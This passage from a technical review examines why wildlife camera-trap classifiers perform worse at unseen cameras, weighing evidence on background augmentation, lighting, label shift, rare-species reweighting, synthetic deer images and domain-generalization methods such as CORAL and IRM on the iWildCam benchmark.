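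The proposed remedy, Connect Later, is to pretrain with generic augmentations and then fine-tune with targeted ones. Fine-tuning the same pretrained network with Copy-Paste gave 36.9, compared with 36.1 for the baseline with Copy-Paste. Both scores have 95% confidence intervals of ±0.7 points, which overlap, so the pretraining may have added nothing. Copy-Paste itself clearly helped, raising the score from 31.2 to 36.9. On CLIP, Connect Later raised the OOD score from 42.8 to 44.2.

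### Comparing each image with its altered copy

Copy-Paste normally adds altered images to the training data as if they were new photographs, so training doesn't use the fact that an original and its altered copy show the same animal in front of different backgrounds. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) uses this fact by pairing each original image $x$ with its altered copy $\tilde{x}$ and adding a penalty to the loss when the network reaches its answer differently for the two.

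The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each species, called a logit, by adding up contributions from many internal features. If $f_u(x)$ is the strength of feature $u$ in image $x$ and $w_{uy}$ is the weight of that feature for the correct species $y$, the contribution is $f_u(x)\,w_{uy}$. Logit attribution matching (LAM) penalizes differences in every contribution to the correct species:

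$$\sum_{u}\big[f_u(x)\,w_{uy}-f_u(\tilde{x})\,w_{uy}\big]^2$$

Suppose that a network has one feature for stripes and one for a particular fallen log, and consider a zebra before and after pasting.

| | Contribution of stripes | Contribution of the log | Total score for "zebra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Pasted onto a scene without the log | 4.8 | 0.2 | 5.0 |

The totals are equal, so a penalty on the total alone would be zero. LAM's penalty is 1.8² + 1.8² = 6.48. Training can reduce it by lowering the weight on the log feature or by making the features respond similarly to both images, though real features are rarely this easy to name.

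LAM raised the OOD macro F1 of a ResNet-50 from 36.5 to 41.2 with Copy-Paste images, and from 33.8 to 36.4 with RandAugment images. RandAugment with LAM therefore did about as well as Copy-Paste alone, without needing masks. Sagawa and colleagues reached 44.0 with standard training, but they had labelled images from more than 3,000 additional cameras.

The 4.7-point gain over plain Copy-Paste may be slightly overstated. The scores of 30.2 for unaltered images and 36.5 for Copy-Paste match those of Gao and colleagues to the decimal, including the margins of error, so they were probably copied from the earlier paper. Part of the gain could come from other differences in training, such as the number of passes over the data. This problem doesn't affect the comparison among penalties. Penalizing differences in the predicted probabilities of all species gave scores between 37.1 and 40.3, depending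 on the formula. Penalizing differences in all the logits gave 34.3, worse than adding the pasted images without any penalty.

On CLIP, all the gains were again smaller.

| CLIP version | Fine-tuning alone | With Copy-Paste | With Copy-Paste and LAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 45.6 |
| ViT-L/14, larger images (336 pixels) | 46.0 | 47.1 | 48.7 |

LAM's penalty covers only the correct species because a picture may contain other animals. If a wildebeest stands behind the labelled zebra, Copy-Paste removes it along with the background. A penalty that covers all species then trains the network to give the same "wildebeest" score whether or not a wildebeest is there. To test this, the researchers made iWildCam-N, in which each animal picture also contains a smaller cut-out of another species that does not overlap the main animal. They dropped the empty images, so scores on iWildCam-N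 are not comparable with those on the ordinary dataset.

On iWildCam-N, plain Copy-Paste scored 28.2 and LAM scored 29.8. Four penalties that covered all species or all features scored between 23.9 and 26.3, which is 1.9 to 4.3 points below plain Copy-Paste. With RandAugment, which leaves the second animal in the picture, the same four penalties lowered the score by 0.3 to 1.4 points. The larger losses with Copy-Paste support the explanation, but the losses with RandAugment must have some other cause as well.

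The quality of the cut-outs also matters. In an experiment on ImageNet-9, a set of everyday photographs in nine broad classes, the researchers placed the cut-out object on a black background in only about 5% of the training images. The test images had random backgrounds. LAM scored 88.1% with the most careful outlines, 86.6% with a less accurate outlining method and 85.9% with plain rectangular boxes. Animals in iWildCam are harder to mask automatically when they are hidden in grass or photographed in infrared, so better masks might improve results there too.

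### Changing the look of the whole image

Some useful alterations keep the original background. Wang and colleagues wanted a method that needed no masks or knowledge of the dataset. They used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine texture. Each pattern has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. Shapes depend mostly on phase, so the animal can still be recognized after the amplitudes change considerably.

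Their method takes an image $x_1$ and an image $x_2$ from another camera. Within a square region of the spectrum, it mixes the amplitudes $A$,

$$A_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\lambda)\,A(x_1)+\lambda\,A(x_2)$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number that sets the strength of the change. It then rebuilds the picture with the phase of $x_1$. The result has the shapes of the first image and some of the brightness, contrast and texture of the second. Finally the method blends in a faint overlay of the second image, pixel by pixel, to restore detail that the mixing has blurred.

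Later in 2025, Wang, Wang and colleagues refined their method in *D-GAP*, replacing the random $\lambda$ with a separate value for each wave pattern. They measured how much a change in each pattern's amplitude would change the training loss, and mixed the patterns with the largest effect most strongly.

| Version | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 46.4 | 31.2 |
| Pixel overlay only | 45.4 | 29.1 |
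| Original method, amplitudes only | 51.3 | 34.2 |
| Original method, both parts | 51.3 | 36.3 |
| D-GAP, amplitudes only | 52.0 | 35.6 |
| D-GAP, both parts | 51.9 | 36.8 |

The overlay alone lowered the score, as MixUp had, but it added one or two points when combined with the amplitudes. The sensitivity map made less difference than the basic idea, since the OOD score was still 36.0 when the team replaced the map with a fixed choice of low frequencies. Each training step takes almost four times as long with D-GAP as with standard training.

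Both versions beat the generic augmentations in the team's tests, where the best rival scored 33.3 against the original method and 34.7 against D-GAP. The team reports that both versions also beat Connect Later on iWildCam, but Qu and Xie's own figure for Connect Later is 36.9, slightly higher than either version's score. It is safer to conclude that mixing amplitudes works about as well as Copy-Paste.

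Copy-Paste uses no data from the new cameras, while Wang and colleagues assume that unlabelled images from those cameras are available during training. A field team will have such images once the cameras have run for a while, but with this approach it would need to retrain the classifier for each new group of sites.

The similar scores also make it harder to tell what misled the original classifier. Copy-Paste replaces the trees and rocks but mostly leaves the animal's pixels unchanged. Mixing amplitudes keeps the outlines of the trees and rocks but changes the tone and texture of the whole picture, including the animal. If both methods help equally, the classifier may have relied on the general look of a camera's pictures as well as on the objects in the background.

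### Generated backgrounds

An image generator could supply more varied scenery than the empty pictures from 243 cameras. One such method, ALIA, automatically edits training photographs using written descriptions of settings. According to *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024), ALIA did better on iWildCam than CutMix, RandAugment and images generated from text alone. The survey gives no iWildCam scores and does not list Copy-Paste among the methods compared, so it is unclear whether generated scenery is better than real scenery from other cameras.

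On Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that pairs most water birds with water and most land birds with land, ALIA raised class-balanced accuracy by 7% compared with other augmentations, but adding real photographs gave higher overall accuracy than ALIA. An editing model may also change the animal when it changes the setting, a risk that pasting avoids. Even a small change could matter, because two similar species of antelope can differ only in small markings.

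### Direct tests of reliance on the background

A gain from augmentation is indirect evidence of a shortcut, because altered images can help a network for several reasons. A direct test keeps the animal and changes the background. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports such a test of CLIP on Waterbirds. CLIP classified 88.3% of water birds correctly in front of water but only 70.1% of the same birds in front of land. For land birds, accuracy was 99.1% in front of land and 90.5% in front of water. The bird pixels were the same in both conditions, so the background must have caused the difference.

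Composite pictures are artificial, so several recent studies instead use CounterAnimal, a dataset of unedited photographs. It shows each kind of animal in usual and unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. *SwordBench* (2026) describes the main finding, that CLIP recognizes the animals reasonably well in their usual surroundings but much worse in unusual ones. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found similar associations by averaging CLIP's predictions over all pictures with the same background. CLIP tended to answer "locomotive" or "bullet train" for pictures with railway tracks, even when the labelled object was something else.

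*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) turns CounterAnimal into a harder test that resembles the case where a species is seen at only one camera. In training, every picture of one animal has one kind of background, and every picture of another animal has a different kind. The test set includes the reversed pairings, and a classifier that has learned the background will fail badly on them. The dataset is small, so results depend heavily on which pictures are in the training set.

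Unlike composites, natural photographs of animals in unusual places also show different animals, in different poses and at different distances. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested how much this matters by replacing the background with plain grey and cropping to the animal. All the CLIP models had scored at least five points lower on the photographs with unusual backgrounds, and a gap remained after the background was removed, so reliance on the background cannot be the only cause of the original gap.

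The same caution applies to camera traps, because animals at an unseen camera differ from those in training in size, angle and lighting as well as background. A test like the one on Waterbirds would involve pasting the same animals onto backgrounds from seen and unseen cameras and comparing a trained classifier's answers. The masks and empty images needed for this test already exist, but the Copy-Paste experiments on iWildCam changed backgrounds only during training, so they measured how much the change helps rather than how much the classifier had relied on the background.

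## How much do lighting, species mix and rare species contribute?

Changing the backgrounds of training images leaves most of the gap between seen and unseen cameras in place. Cameras also differ in lighting and in the animals that pass them, and many species appear in only a few training pictures. Lighting probably matters, but neither the Southwest study nor the original iWildCam benchmark measured its effect separately. We can show by arithmetic that a new mix of species can lower a classifier's score, but not how much of the iWildCam gap this explains. The evidence is best for rare species. In one controlled experiment, artificial pictures of deer reduced errors on real deer at unseen cameras by 39%, with almost no loss of performance on other species.

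### Daylight, white flash and infrared

Camera traps take colour pictures by day and use a white or infrared flash at night. A white flash keeps some colour. An infrared flash, which animals barely notice, gives a grey picture, so the classifier can't use the colour of an animal's coat.

A flash also lights the scene unevenly. An animal ten metres away receives about a quarter of the light that falls on one five metres away, so near animals can look washed out and distant ones too dark. In poor light the camera needs a longer exposure, which blurs moving animals. Beery and colleagues list poor lighting and motion blur among six common difficulties in camera-trap pictures, and several can occur at once. In one burst from a camera not used in training, their detector missed a dimly lit opossum that was visible only in the first frame.

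Dark and blurred pictures are hard to classify, so they lower the score at both seen and unseen cameras. Lighting widens the gap between the two only if it lowers accuracy more at unseen cameras. This could happen if all the training pictures of a species came from infrared cameras and the new camera had a white flash. A network might also learn that grey pictures usually show nocturnal animals, a clue that would be missing at a white-flash camera.

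The Southwest study suggests that something like this happens, since its detectors did better on difficult single frames at seen cameras than at unseen ones. But it does not report errors separately for day and night or for each type of flash, and it treats overall lighting as part of what makes a site new. Koh and colleagues list illumination and colour among the differences between iWildCam cameras, but their scores combine day and night pictures.

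The iWildCam data include the date and time of each image, so researchers could score day and night images separately. A lower score at night would not show that lighting was the cause, because different species are active then and some of them are rare. A better test would take species that appear both by day and by night, and check whether the gap in scores between seen and unseen cameras is wider at night.

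*Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes* (Beery, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports that 53% of the test pictures of deer from seen sites in the Southwest were taken at night, compared with 56% of those from unseen sites. Even if the error rate were 30 points higher at night, this three-point difference would add only about one point to the overall error. The larger share of night pictures alone therefore doesn't explain why deer were harder to classify at unseen sites. The type of flash or the quality of the night pictures could still have contributed.

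Mixing the tones and textures of pictures from different cameras raised OOD macro F1 by about five points. However, the method changes more than brightness, so this gain doesn't isolate the effect of lighting.

### Each camera has its own mix of animals

The most common animals in iWildCam2020-WILDS are the ocellated turkey and great curassow, from the Americas, and the impala and black-fronted duiker, from Africa, so no camera could record all four. The species mix also varies within a region, partly because the same animals pass a camera repeatedly. Half of the cameras recorded fewer than five classes, and the share of empty images also varies widely.

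Machine-learning researchers call a change in these proportions label shift. It can lower a score even if the classifier recognizes every species as well as before. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of ocelots and mistakes 1% of all other images for ocelots. The table shows the results for 1,000 images from a site where ocelots are common and 1,000 from a site where they are rare.

| Ocelots in 1,000 images | Correct "ocelot" answers | Wrong "ocelot" answers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
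|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 8 | about 10 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

F1 falls by 27 points at the second site, although the classifier is no worse at telling ocelots from other animals. The second site has fewer ocelots, so other animals mislabeled as ocelots make up a larger share of the images labeled ocelot.

It is unclear how much of the real gap arises this way. Differences in species mix probably explain little of the drop in the Southwest study, because its two test sets had similar overall proportions of species. Koh and colleagues do not estimate the effect of species mix on the iWildCam gap. They suggest that networks also learn to associate certain animals with certain cameras, and correcting the overall proportions would not remove that shortcut.

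### Correcting the probabilities for a new site

A classifier's probabilities depend partly on the picture and partly on how common each species was in training. If a team knows the proportions at the new site, it can replace the old ones without retraining. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the model's probability of species $y$ for picture $x$, $p(y)$ the share of that species in training, and $q(y)$ its share at the new site. Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability

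$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,\dfrac{q(y)}{p(y)}}{\sum_{k}p(k\mid x)\,\dfrac{q(k)}{p(k)}}$$

where the sum runs over all species $k$ and makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose a model's training pictures were 75% cows and 25% impalas, and the new site has 10% cows and 90% impalas. For one picture, the model gives "cow" a probability of 0.6.

| Step | Cow | Impala |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.60 | 0.40 |
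| Share in training | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Share at the new site | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Probability × new share ÷ old share | 0.08 | 1.44 |
| Divided by the total, 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The answer changes from "cow" to "impala". The picture was already evidence for an impala, since it lowered the probability of "cow" to 0.6 from the 0.75 that the training proportions alone would give.

The correction assumes that pictures of a given species have the same distribution at both sites. This is usually false for a new camera, because the animals appear against different scenery, in different light and at a different distance. The correction also needs the classifier's probabilities to be accurate, so it might not fix high-confidence errors like those in the Southwest study.

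The new proportions must come from somewhere too. A team could label a random sample of pictures, or it could work backwards from the classifier's answers. Suppose that at seen cameras the classifier answers "cow" for 90% of cows and 20% of impalas. If it answers "cow" for 27% of pictures at the new site, the share of cows $c$ satisfies

$$0.9c+0.2(1-c)=0.27$$

which gives $c=0.10$. But if the new scenery causes it to mistake 30% of impalas for cows instead of 20%, it will answer "cow" for 36% of the pictures. The same calculation then gives a share of 23%, more than twice the true one.

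If a team sets a rare species' share to zero because nobody has seen it at the site, its corrected probability is zero for every picture, so the program could never report the first sighting. That sighting may be the most valuable picture of the project.

### Few pictures from few places

Camera-trap data have a long tail, meaning that a few classes supply most of the images and many classes share the rest. In iWildCam2020-WILDS, "empty" and the nine most common animals account for about 69% of the images. The other 172 classes average about 370 images each, and many have far fewer.

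When a species has few pictures, the network has few examples of the animal at different ages, in different poses and from different angles. If those pictures all come from one or two cameras, the network also learns to associate the species with those cameras' backgrounds.

The usual remedy is to give rare species more weight in training. Koh and colleagues tried the simplest version, giving every class the same total weight, on iWildCam2020-WILDS.

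| Training | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 | Gap | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ERM) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 71.6% |
| Equal weight for each class | 42.2 | 26.2 | 16.0 | 68.8% |

Reweighting lowered macro F1 by 4.8 points at both seen and unseen cameras, so the gap between them did not change. The drop is surprising because reweighting is meant to help the rare species that macro F1 emphasizes.

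One likely reason is that the weights become extreme. The training set has 48,021 empty images, so an image from a class with only eight images counts about 6,000 times as much as an empty one. The network can reduce the loss on those eight images by memorizing them, which does not help it recognize the species elsewhere. Once it has memorized them, their loss is close to zero, so multiplying it by a large weight has little effect.

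Reweighting also makes the network behave as if all species were equally common, so it will predict rare ones too often. If a species appears in ten of the OOD test set's 42,791 images and the classifier wrongly predicts it in 0.1% of the others, there are about 43 false sightings. Even if the classifier gets all ten real ones right, its F1 for that species is only about 0.32.

The seventh-placed team in the 2019 competition also lost about a point of macro F1 (on a scale of 100) when it balanced the classes. Gentler weights or other methods could still help. The 2021 winners used one such method, Balanced Group Softmax, but its separate effect is unknown.

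### Weighting the difficult images

Class weights treat all images of a species alike, although some are much harder than others. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attentional Biased Stochastic Gradient for Imbalanced Classification*, proposed a method called ABSGD that gives each image its own weight. At every training step, the weight of image $i$ is

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(\ell_i/\lambda)}{s}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the image's current loss, $s$ is a running average of the exponentials over recent images, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights differ. Networks tend to have higher losses on rare classes, so those classes gain weight without anyone having to count their images.

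The usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct species, so with $\lambda=1$ the weight is proportional to $1/p$. An image with $p=0.1$ then counts nine times as much as one with $p=0.9$. With $\lambda=10$ it counts only about 25% more, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches standard training.

Weighting some examples much more heavily than others from the start of training can prevent the network from learning good general features, so Qi and colleagues first train it normally and then switch to ABSGD. They tested the method on iNaturalist 2018, which has 437,000 photographs of 8,142 species. As in camera-trap data, many of the species have few photographs.

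| Method, with a ResNet-50 | Accuracy on iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 65.8% |
| Focal loss with class weights | 61.1% |
| LDAM | 68.0% |
| Standard training, then retraining the last layer with balanced classes | 68.2% |
| ABSGD with class weights | 69.8% |

Focal loss gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently, and LDAM requires the network to separate rare classes from the others by a wider margin. The figures for the rival methods come from earlier papers, so differences in training may explain part of the ranking. The table still shows that methods for uneven classes can help or hurt on the same data. It covers photographs taken by people rather than fixed cameras, and doesn't measure performance at new sites.

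The size of ABSGD's own effect is also uncertain. On a very uneven version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday objects, the 2020 paper reports a gain from 70.5% to 73.1% without class weights. The published version, *Attentional-Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), reports a smaller gain, from 71.8% to 72.4%.

Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a web page that collects published scores, lists ABSGD with a macro F1 of 33.0 at unseen cameras, two points above the original baseline of 31.0. However, it also lists a later run of standard training at 33.3, so there is no clear evidence that ABSGD helps.

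Wrong labels may limit how much ABSGD can help on camera-trap data. An empty frame labelled "deer" has a high loss because the label is wrong, and ABSGD gives it extra weight. Qi and colleagues note that a negative $\lambda$ gives high-loss examples less weight, which suits data with many wrong labels. iWildCam has both rare species and wrong labels, and since either can cause a high loss, ABSGD can't use loss alone to tell them apart.

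### An experiment with artificial deer

All of these weighting methods reuse the same few pictures. Beery and colleagues instead created new pictures and tested whether they helped at cameras the classifier had never seen. They used the images from the 2018 Southwest study, whose 13,553 training pictures included only 44 of deer, compared with 2,514 of opossums.

Deer are rare at those ten training cameras, but the larger Caltech collection has many images of them. The researchers could therefore study a species with few training examples and still measure its error on thousands of test images. The original unseen cameras had recorded no deer, so they added about 16,000 images from 65 more locations to the validation and test sets, including about 6,000 of deer. They removed badgers and foxes, the other two rare classes, to focus on deer.

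The researchers gave the classifier crops from hand-drawn boxes, so a failure to find the animal could not affect the result. They also removed all animal pictures from the ImageNet data used for pretraining, because the network might otherwise have learned to recognize deer before the experiment began.

They made additional deer pictures in four ways:

1. TrapCam-AirSim, the simulator from the 2019 competition, placed computer-generated deer in small landscapes with randomly arranged trees, rocks and logs.
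2. TrapCam-Unity placed them in a larger, nearly photorealistic forest, using up to 17 animated deer models.
3. The team pasted computer-generated deer onto real empty camera-trap images.
4. The team cut out the 44 real deer by hand and pasted them onto real empty images.

For night scenes, the two programs used a spotlight beside the camera to imitate a flash. Small reflective balls on the deer's eyes reproduced the bright eyeshine seen in real night pictures.

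Adding even 120 artificial pictures helped. The table shows the change in error relative to training on real pictures alone. For deer, error is the share of deer pictures that the classifier mislabels.

| Added deer pictures | Deer error at unseen cameras | Average error on other species at unseen cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 120 computer-generated | Down 28% | Up less than 0.5% |
| 100,000 computer-generated | Down 39% | Up less than 0.5% |
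| 1.4 million computer-generated | Down 88% | Up 13% |
| 50,000 from TrapCam-Unity and 50,000 pasted real deer | Down 54% | Up less than 2% |

The combination in the last row reduced the deer error to 36%. If the reductions are relative, as the wording suggests, the original classifier had misidentified about 78% of deer at unseen cameras. The team ran the 100,000-picture experiment three times, and the deer error had a standard deviation of 2%, so random variation in training does not explain the gain.

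The 88% reduction in deer error overstates the improvement, since a program that always answered "deer" would have no deer error. With 1.4 million artificial deer, about 99% of the training pictures showed deer, and the network began to label other animals "deer" as well. This problem began somewhere above 325,000 artificial pictures. With 100,000, deer already made up almost nine-tenths of the training set, but error on the other species barely rose.

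A control experiment shows that the gain did not come from the larger share of deer in training. The researchers repeated the 44 real deer pictures until deer were as common as they had been with 100,000 artificial pictures. The classifier did worse at unseen cameras than with the original uneven data, because it memorized the repeated pictures. This fits the poor result of reweighting on iWildCam, since repeating images has much the same effect as giving them more weight.

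Pasting the same 44 deer onto new backgrounds, by contrast, greatly improved recognition. The deer had not changed, so the original classifier must have relied partly on the scenes around them. However, some of the empty images used as backgrounds came from the test cameras, and training on them may account for some of the gain. TrapCam-Unity used no images from the test cameras and did slightly better at unseen sites.

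The team also varied the deer's pose, the daylight and the animal model one at a time. Each change helped, and varying all three gave the best result among the daytime sets. Adding night scenes had the largest effect. A network trained only on daytime deer learns that deer appear by day, but about half of the real deer pictures were taken at night. The gain therefore shows that a rare species needs both day and night examples, but not that lighting explains the gap for common species.

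Adding computer-generated deer to the training data made the classifier worse at recognizing real deer at the cameras it was trained on. Nearly every deer test picture from those cameras closely resembled a training picture, even though the two sets came from different days, because the same animals kept returning to the same spots. The original classifier could therefore do well by memorizing the training pictures. With more varied deer in training, the classifier had to learn more general features of deer, which helped at new sites but not at the old ones, so a team that checked accuracy only at the old sites would have rejected the method.

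The experiment covers only deer, which are easier to simulate than many animals because ready-made 3D models exist. For an animal without one, a graphics artist would have to build it. The researchers also used labelled deer images from unseen cameras to decide when to stop training, and a project studying a truly rare species would not have such images. Current classifiers are usually pretrained on images of many animals, so they may gain less from artificial images than this network, whose pretraining included no animals.

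## Do training methods designed for new domains beat standard training?

Standard training pools the images from all cameras and ignores which camera took each one. Since about 2016, researchers have proposed many methods that use the camera's identity to learn patterns that hold at every camera. On iWildCam2020-WILDS, these methods have rarely beaten standard training at unseen cameras by more than a point or two, and some have done far worse. Most methods that add unlabelled images from thousands of other cameras haven't done much better.

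### CORAL, IRM and Group DRO

Koh and colleagues tested three well-known methods on iWildCam, treating each of the 243 training cameras as a domain. In the formulas below, $L_d$ is the model's average loss on images from camera $d$.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, trains a network so that its internal features have similar statistics at every camera. A ResNet-50 summarizes each image as 2,048 numbers, called features, and its last layer computes a score for each species from them. CORAL measures the mean $\mu_d$ and covariance $C_d$ of the features at each camera. For every pair of cameras $d$ and $e$, it adds a penalty to the loss which, apart from constants, is

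$$\lambda\left(\lVert\mu_d-\mu_e\rVert^2+\lVert C_d-C_e\rVert^2\right)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of squared entries and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A feature that responds to one camera's water trough would have a different mean there, so the penalty discourages it.

IRM, or invariant risk minimization, allows the features to differ between cameras but requires the same last layer to be the best one for all of them. Checking this exactly is impractical, so the usual version multiplies all of the model's scores $f$ by a number $s$ and checks whether changing $s$ would reduce the loss at any single camera:

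$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left[L_d(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial L_d(s f)}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s=1}\right)^2\right]$$

If the derivative is zero at every camera, making the scores larger or smaller would not lower the loss at any of them. Suppose a network relies on a trough that predicts cows perfectly at one camera and badly at another. More confident scores would lower the loss at the first camera, and less confident scores would lower it at the second, so the penalty is positive.

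Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the loss at the training camera where it is highest, $\max_d L_d(f)$, instead of the average loss, without adding a penalty. In practice, it keeps a weight for each camera and multiplies it by $e^{\eta L_d}$ at each update. Koh and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.01. If one camera's loss stays at 2 and another's at 0.5, the ratio of the first camera's weight to the second's grows by a factor of about 4.5 over 100 updates.

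### Why camera traps are a poor fit

CORAL works best when every domain has roughly the same mix of classes. Suppose a network has a feature that is 1 for ocelots and 0 for cows. Its mean is 0.2 at a camera where 20% of the pictures show ocelots, and 0.9 at a camera where 90% do. CORAL penalizes this difference, although the feature separates the two animals perfectly. Training can reduce the penalty only by shrinking the gap between the feature's values for ocelots and cows. Half of the iWildCam cameras recorded fewer than five classes, so conflicts between the penalty and useful features must be common.

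IRM has a related problem with unclear pictures. If a blurred shape could be a cow or a deer, the best guess is whichever animal is more common at that camera. The best last layer therefore differs between a camera that mostly photographs cows and one that mostly photographs deer, even if the network doesn't use the scenery at all.

Habitat is a problem for both methods because it varies from camera to camera but also helps identify the animals. Discarding it adds the fixed amount of error that Gao and colleagues calculated.

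Group DRO is useful if the training camera with the highest loss resembles the hard cases the model will later have to classify. But a camera may have the highest loss because its labels are wrong or its pictures are too dark for anyone to identify the animals. Group DRO would then focus training on images from which the network can learn very little.

The problem is worse because some cameras have far more images than others. Koh and colleagues sampled all cameras equally often for these methods, so an image from a camera with 20 images counted 100 times as much as one from a camera with 2,000. CORAL and IRM also need several images from the same camera in each batch, the small group of images used for one training step. Koh and colleagues drew eight images per camera by default, so a batch of 16, the size they used on iWildCam, would cover two cameras.

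Eight images are very few for estimating a covariance matrix of 2,048 features, which has about 2.1 million distinct entries. The 243 cameras also form 29,403 pairs, and twelve passes through the training data take about 97,000 steps, so CORAL would compare each pair only about three times.

### The original results

| Method | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 | Gap | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
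| Standard training (ERM) | 47.0 ± 1.4 | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 16.0 | 75.7% ± 0.3 | 71.6% ± 2.5 |
| CORAL | 43.5 ± 3.5 | 32.8 ± 0.1 | 10.7 | 73.7% ± 0.4 | 73.3% ± 4.3 |
| Group DRO | 37.5 ± 1.7 | 23.9 ± 2.1 | 13.6 | 71.6% ± 2.7 | 72.7% ± 2.0 |
| IRM | 22.4 ± 7.7 | 15.1 ± 4.9 | 7.3 | 59.9% ± 8.1 | 59.8% ± 3.7 |

The ranges are standard deviations over three random seeds. All three methods have a smaller gap than standard training, but mainly because they do worse at seen cameras. IRM has the smallest gap and by far the lowest scores.

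CORAL is the only one of these methods that scored higher than standard training at unseen cameras, by 1.8 points. With three seeds each, a t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.14, so chance could easily explain the difference. CORAL's standard deviation of 0.1 at unseen cameras is probably luck, since the standard deviation of its ID score was 3.5. On the 32 OOD validation cameras it scored 37.0, slightly below standard training's 37.4. Even if the gain is real, it might have come from sampling the cameras equally rather than from CORAL's penalty. Koh and colleagues did not count the result as an improvement.

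On the OOD test set, Group DRO's macro F1 was 7.1 points lower than that of standard training. Its accuracy was 1.1 points higher, but that difference is well within the variation between seeds. On the other three sets of images (ID validation, OOD validation and ID test), Group DRO scored lower on both measures.

Group DRO's macro F1 was probably lower because the method did worse on rare species, which hardly affect accuracy. It gives extra weight to difficult cameras, so a species that appears only at easier cameras gets less weight than in standard training, even if it is rare.

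### The suspected fault in the IRM penalty

Koh and colleagues suspected that IRM did so badly because of how the program estimates its penalty, which is the square of an average derivative. Squaring an average over a few images tends to overestimate the penalty, because random variation adds to the result. The usual program therefore splits a camera's images into two halves, computes the average derivative for each half and multiplies the two. The product is correct on average if the halves are independent samples.

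The two derivatives that the program multiplies are not independent if they come from a camera with few images and no image appears twice. Suppose a camera has only two images, one with a derivative of +1 and the other with −1. The true average is 0, so the penalty should be 0, but the program always multiplies +1 by −1 and gets −1. Because training minimizes the loss plus the penalty, it can lower the total by pushing the two derivatives further apart, which does not help the classifier work at other cameras.

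The explanation is plausible because many iWildCam cameras have few images, but Koh and colleagues did not test it and called for further investigation. The low score is therefore weak evidence against the idea behind IRM.

### What happened with more tuning

Koh and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay for standard training, then reused the best one for the other methods. This put any method that needed a different learning rate at a disadvantage. They also tried only three penalty weights for CORAL and four for IRM, and left Group DRO's step size at its default.

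Gao and colleagues later tuned CORAL and IRM with ten runs each, the same number as for the augmentations in their Copy-Paste comparison. They also tested CDAN, in which a second network is trained to identify where an image came from, using the classifier's features and species prediction. The classifier is trained to produce features that make this second network fail. The table repeats their score for LISA, which blends images of the same species from different cameras.

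| Method | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 46.5 | 30.2 |
| CORAL | 42.4 | 30.3 |
| LISA | 45.4 | 29.6 |
| CDAN | 41.2 | 28.6 |
| IRM | 39.4 | 27.8 |

IRM improved from 15.1 to 27.8 but still did worse than standard training. The improvement suggests that most of its earlier deficit came from the set-up rather than the method's basic idea. CORAL's advantage shrank to 0.1 points, with a standard error of 0.6 on its own score. These methods also have some effective robustness, but it at most offsets their lower in-distribution scores.

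LISA had looked more promising on other data. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022), it raised accuracy from 70.3% to 77.1% on tumour slides from a new hospital, although both figures varied by more than six points between seeds. Gao and colleagues also found a gain on those slides, from 65.2% to 73.6%. Blending images may suit tissue better because two blended samples can still look like tissue, while blending can distort an animal.

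### Fish and other later methods

Fish compares the directions in which different cameras would change the network. The gradient $G_d$ of the loss at camera $d$ shows how each weight affects that loss. If the gradients of two cameras point the same way, a training step that helps at one also helps at the other. The objective, from *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, is

$$L-\gamma\,\overline{G_i\cdot G_j}$$

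where $L$ is the ordinary average loss, the bar means an average over all pairs of cameras, and $\gamma$ sets how much agreement counts. Optimizing this directly is slow, so Fish approximates it in four steps:

1. Copy the current network.
2. Train the copy on one batch from a camera, then on one batch from the next, and so on.
3. Move the original network part of the way towards the copy.
4. Repeat with a new selection of cameras.

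On iWildCam, the researchers started from a network already fully trained with the standard method and used ten cameras per round. In their main results, Fish reached an OOD macro F1 of 22.0, against 25.1 for their own run of standard training. This 3.1-point loss is larger than the one-point loss in the paper's detailed iWildCam results. Both runs used the first version of the benchmark, so the scores are not comparable with those above.

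More recent tests also show no improvement over standard training, or only a small one. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) presents DCCL, which trains a network to give images of the same class similar features even when they come from different domains. With a ResNet-50, DCCL scored 32.7 on iWildCam, compared with 31.3 for standard training and 30.2 for PCL, an earlier, similar method. The paper gives no spread for these scores, and changing the random seed can shift a score by about as much as DCCL's 1.4-point gain over standard training.

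Wizwand lists two 2023 extensions of CORAL with scores of 34.6 and 33.9. They beat the original baseline by about three points, but they beat a later run of standard training, which scored 33.3, by only about one point.

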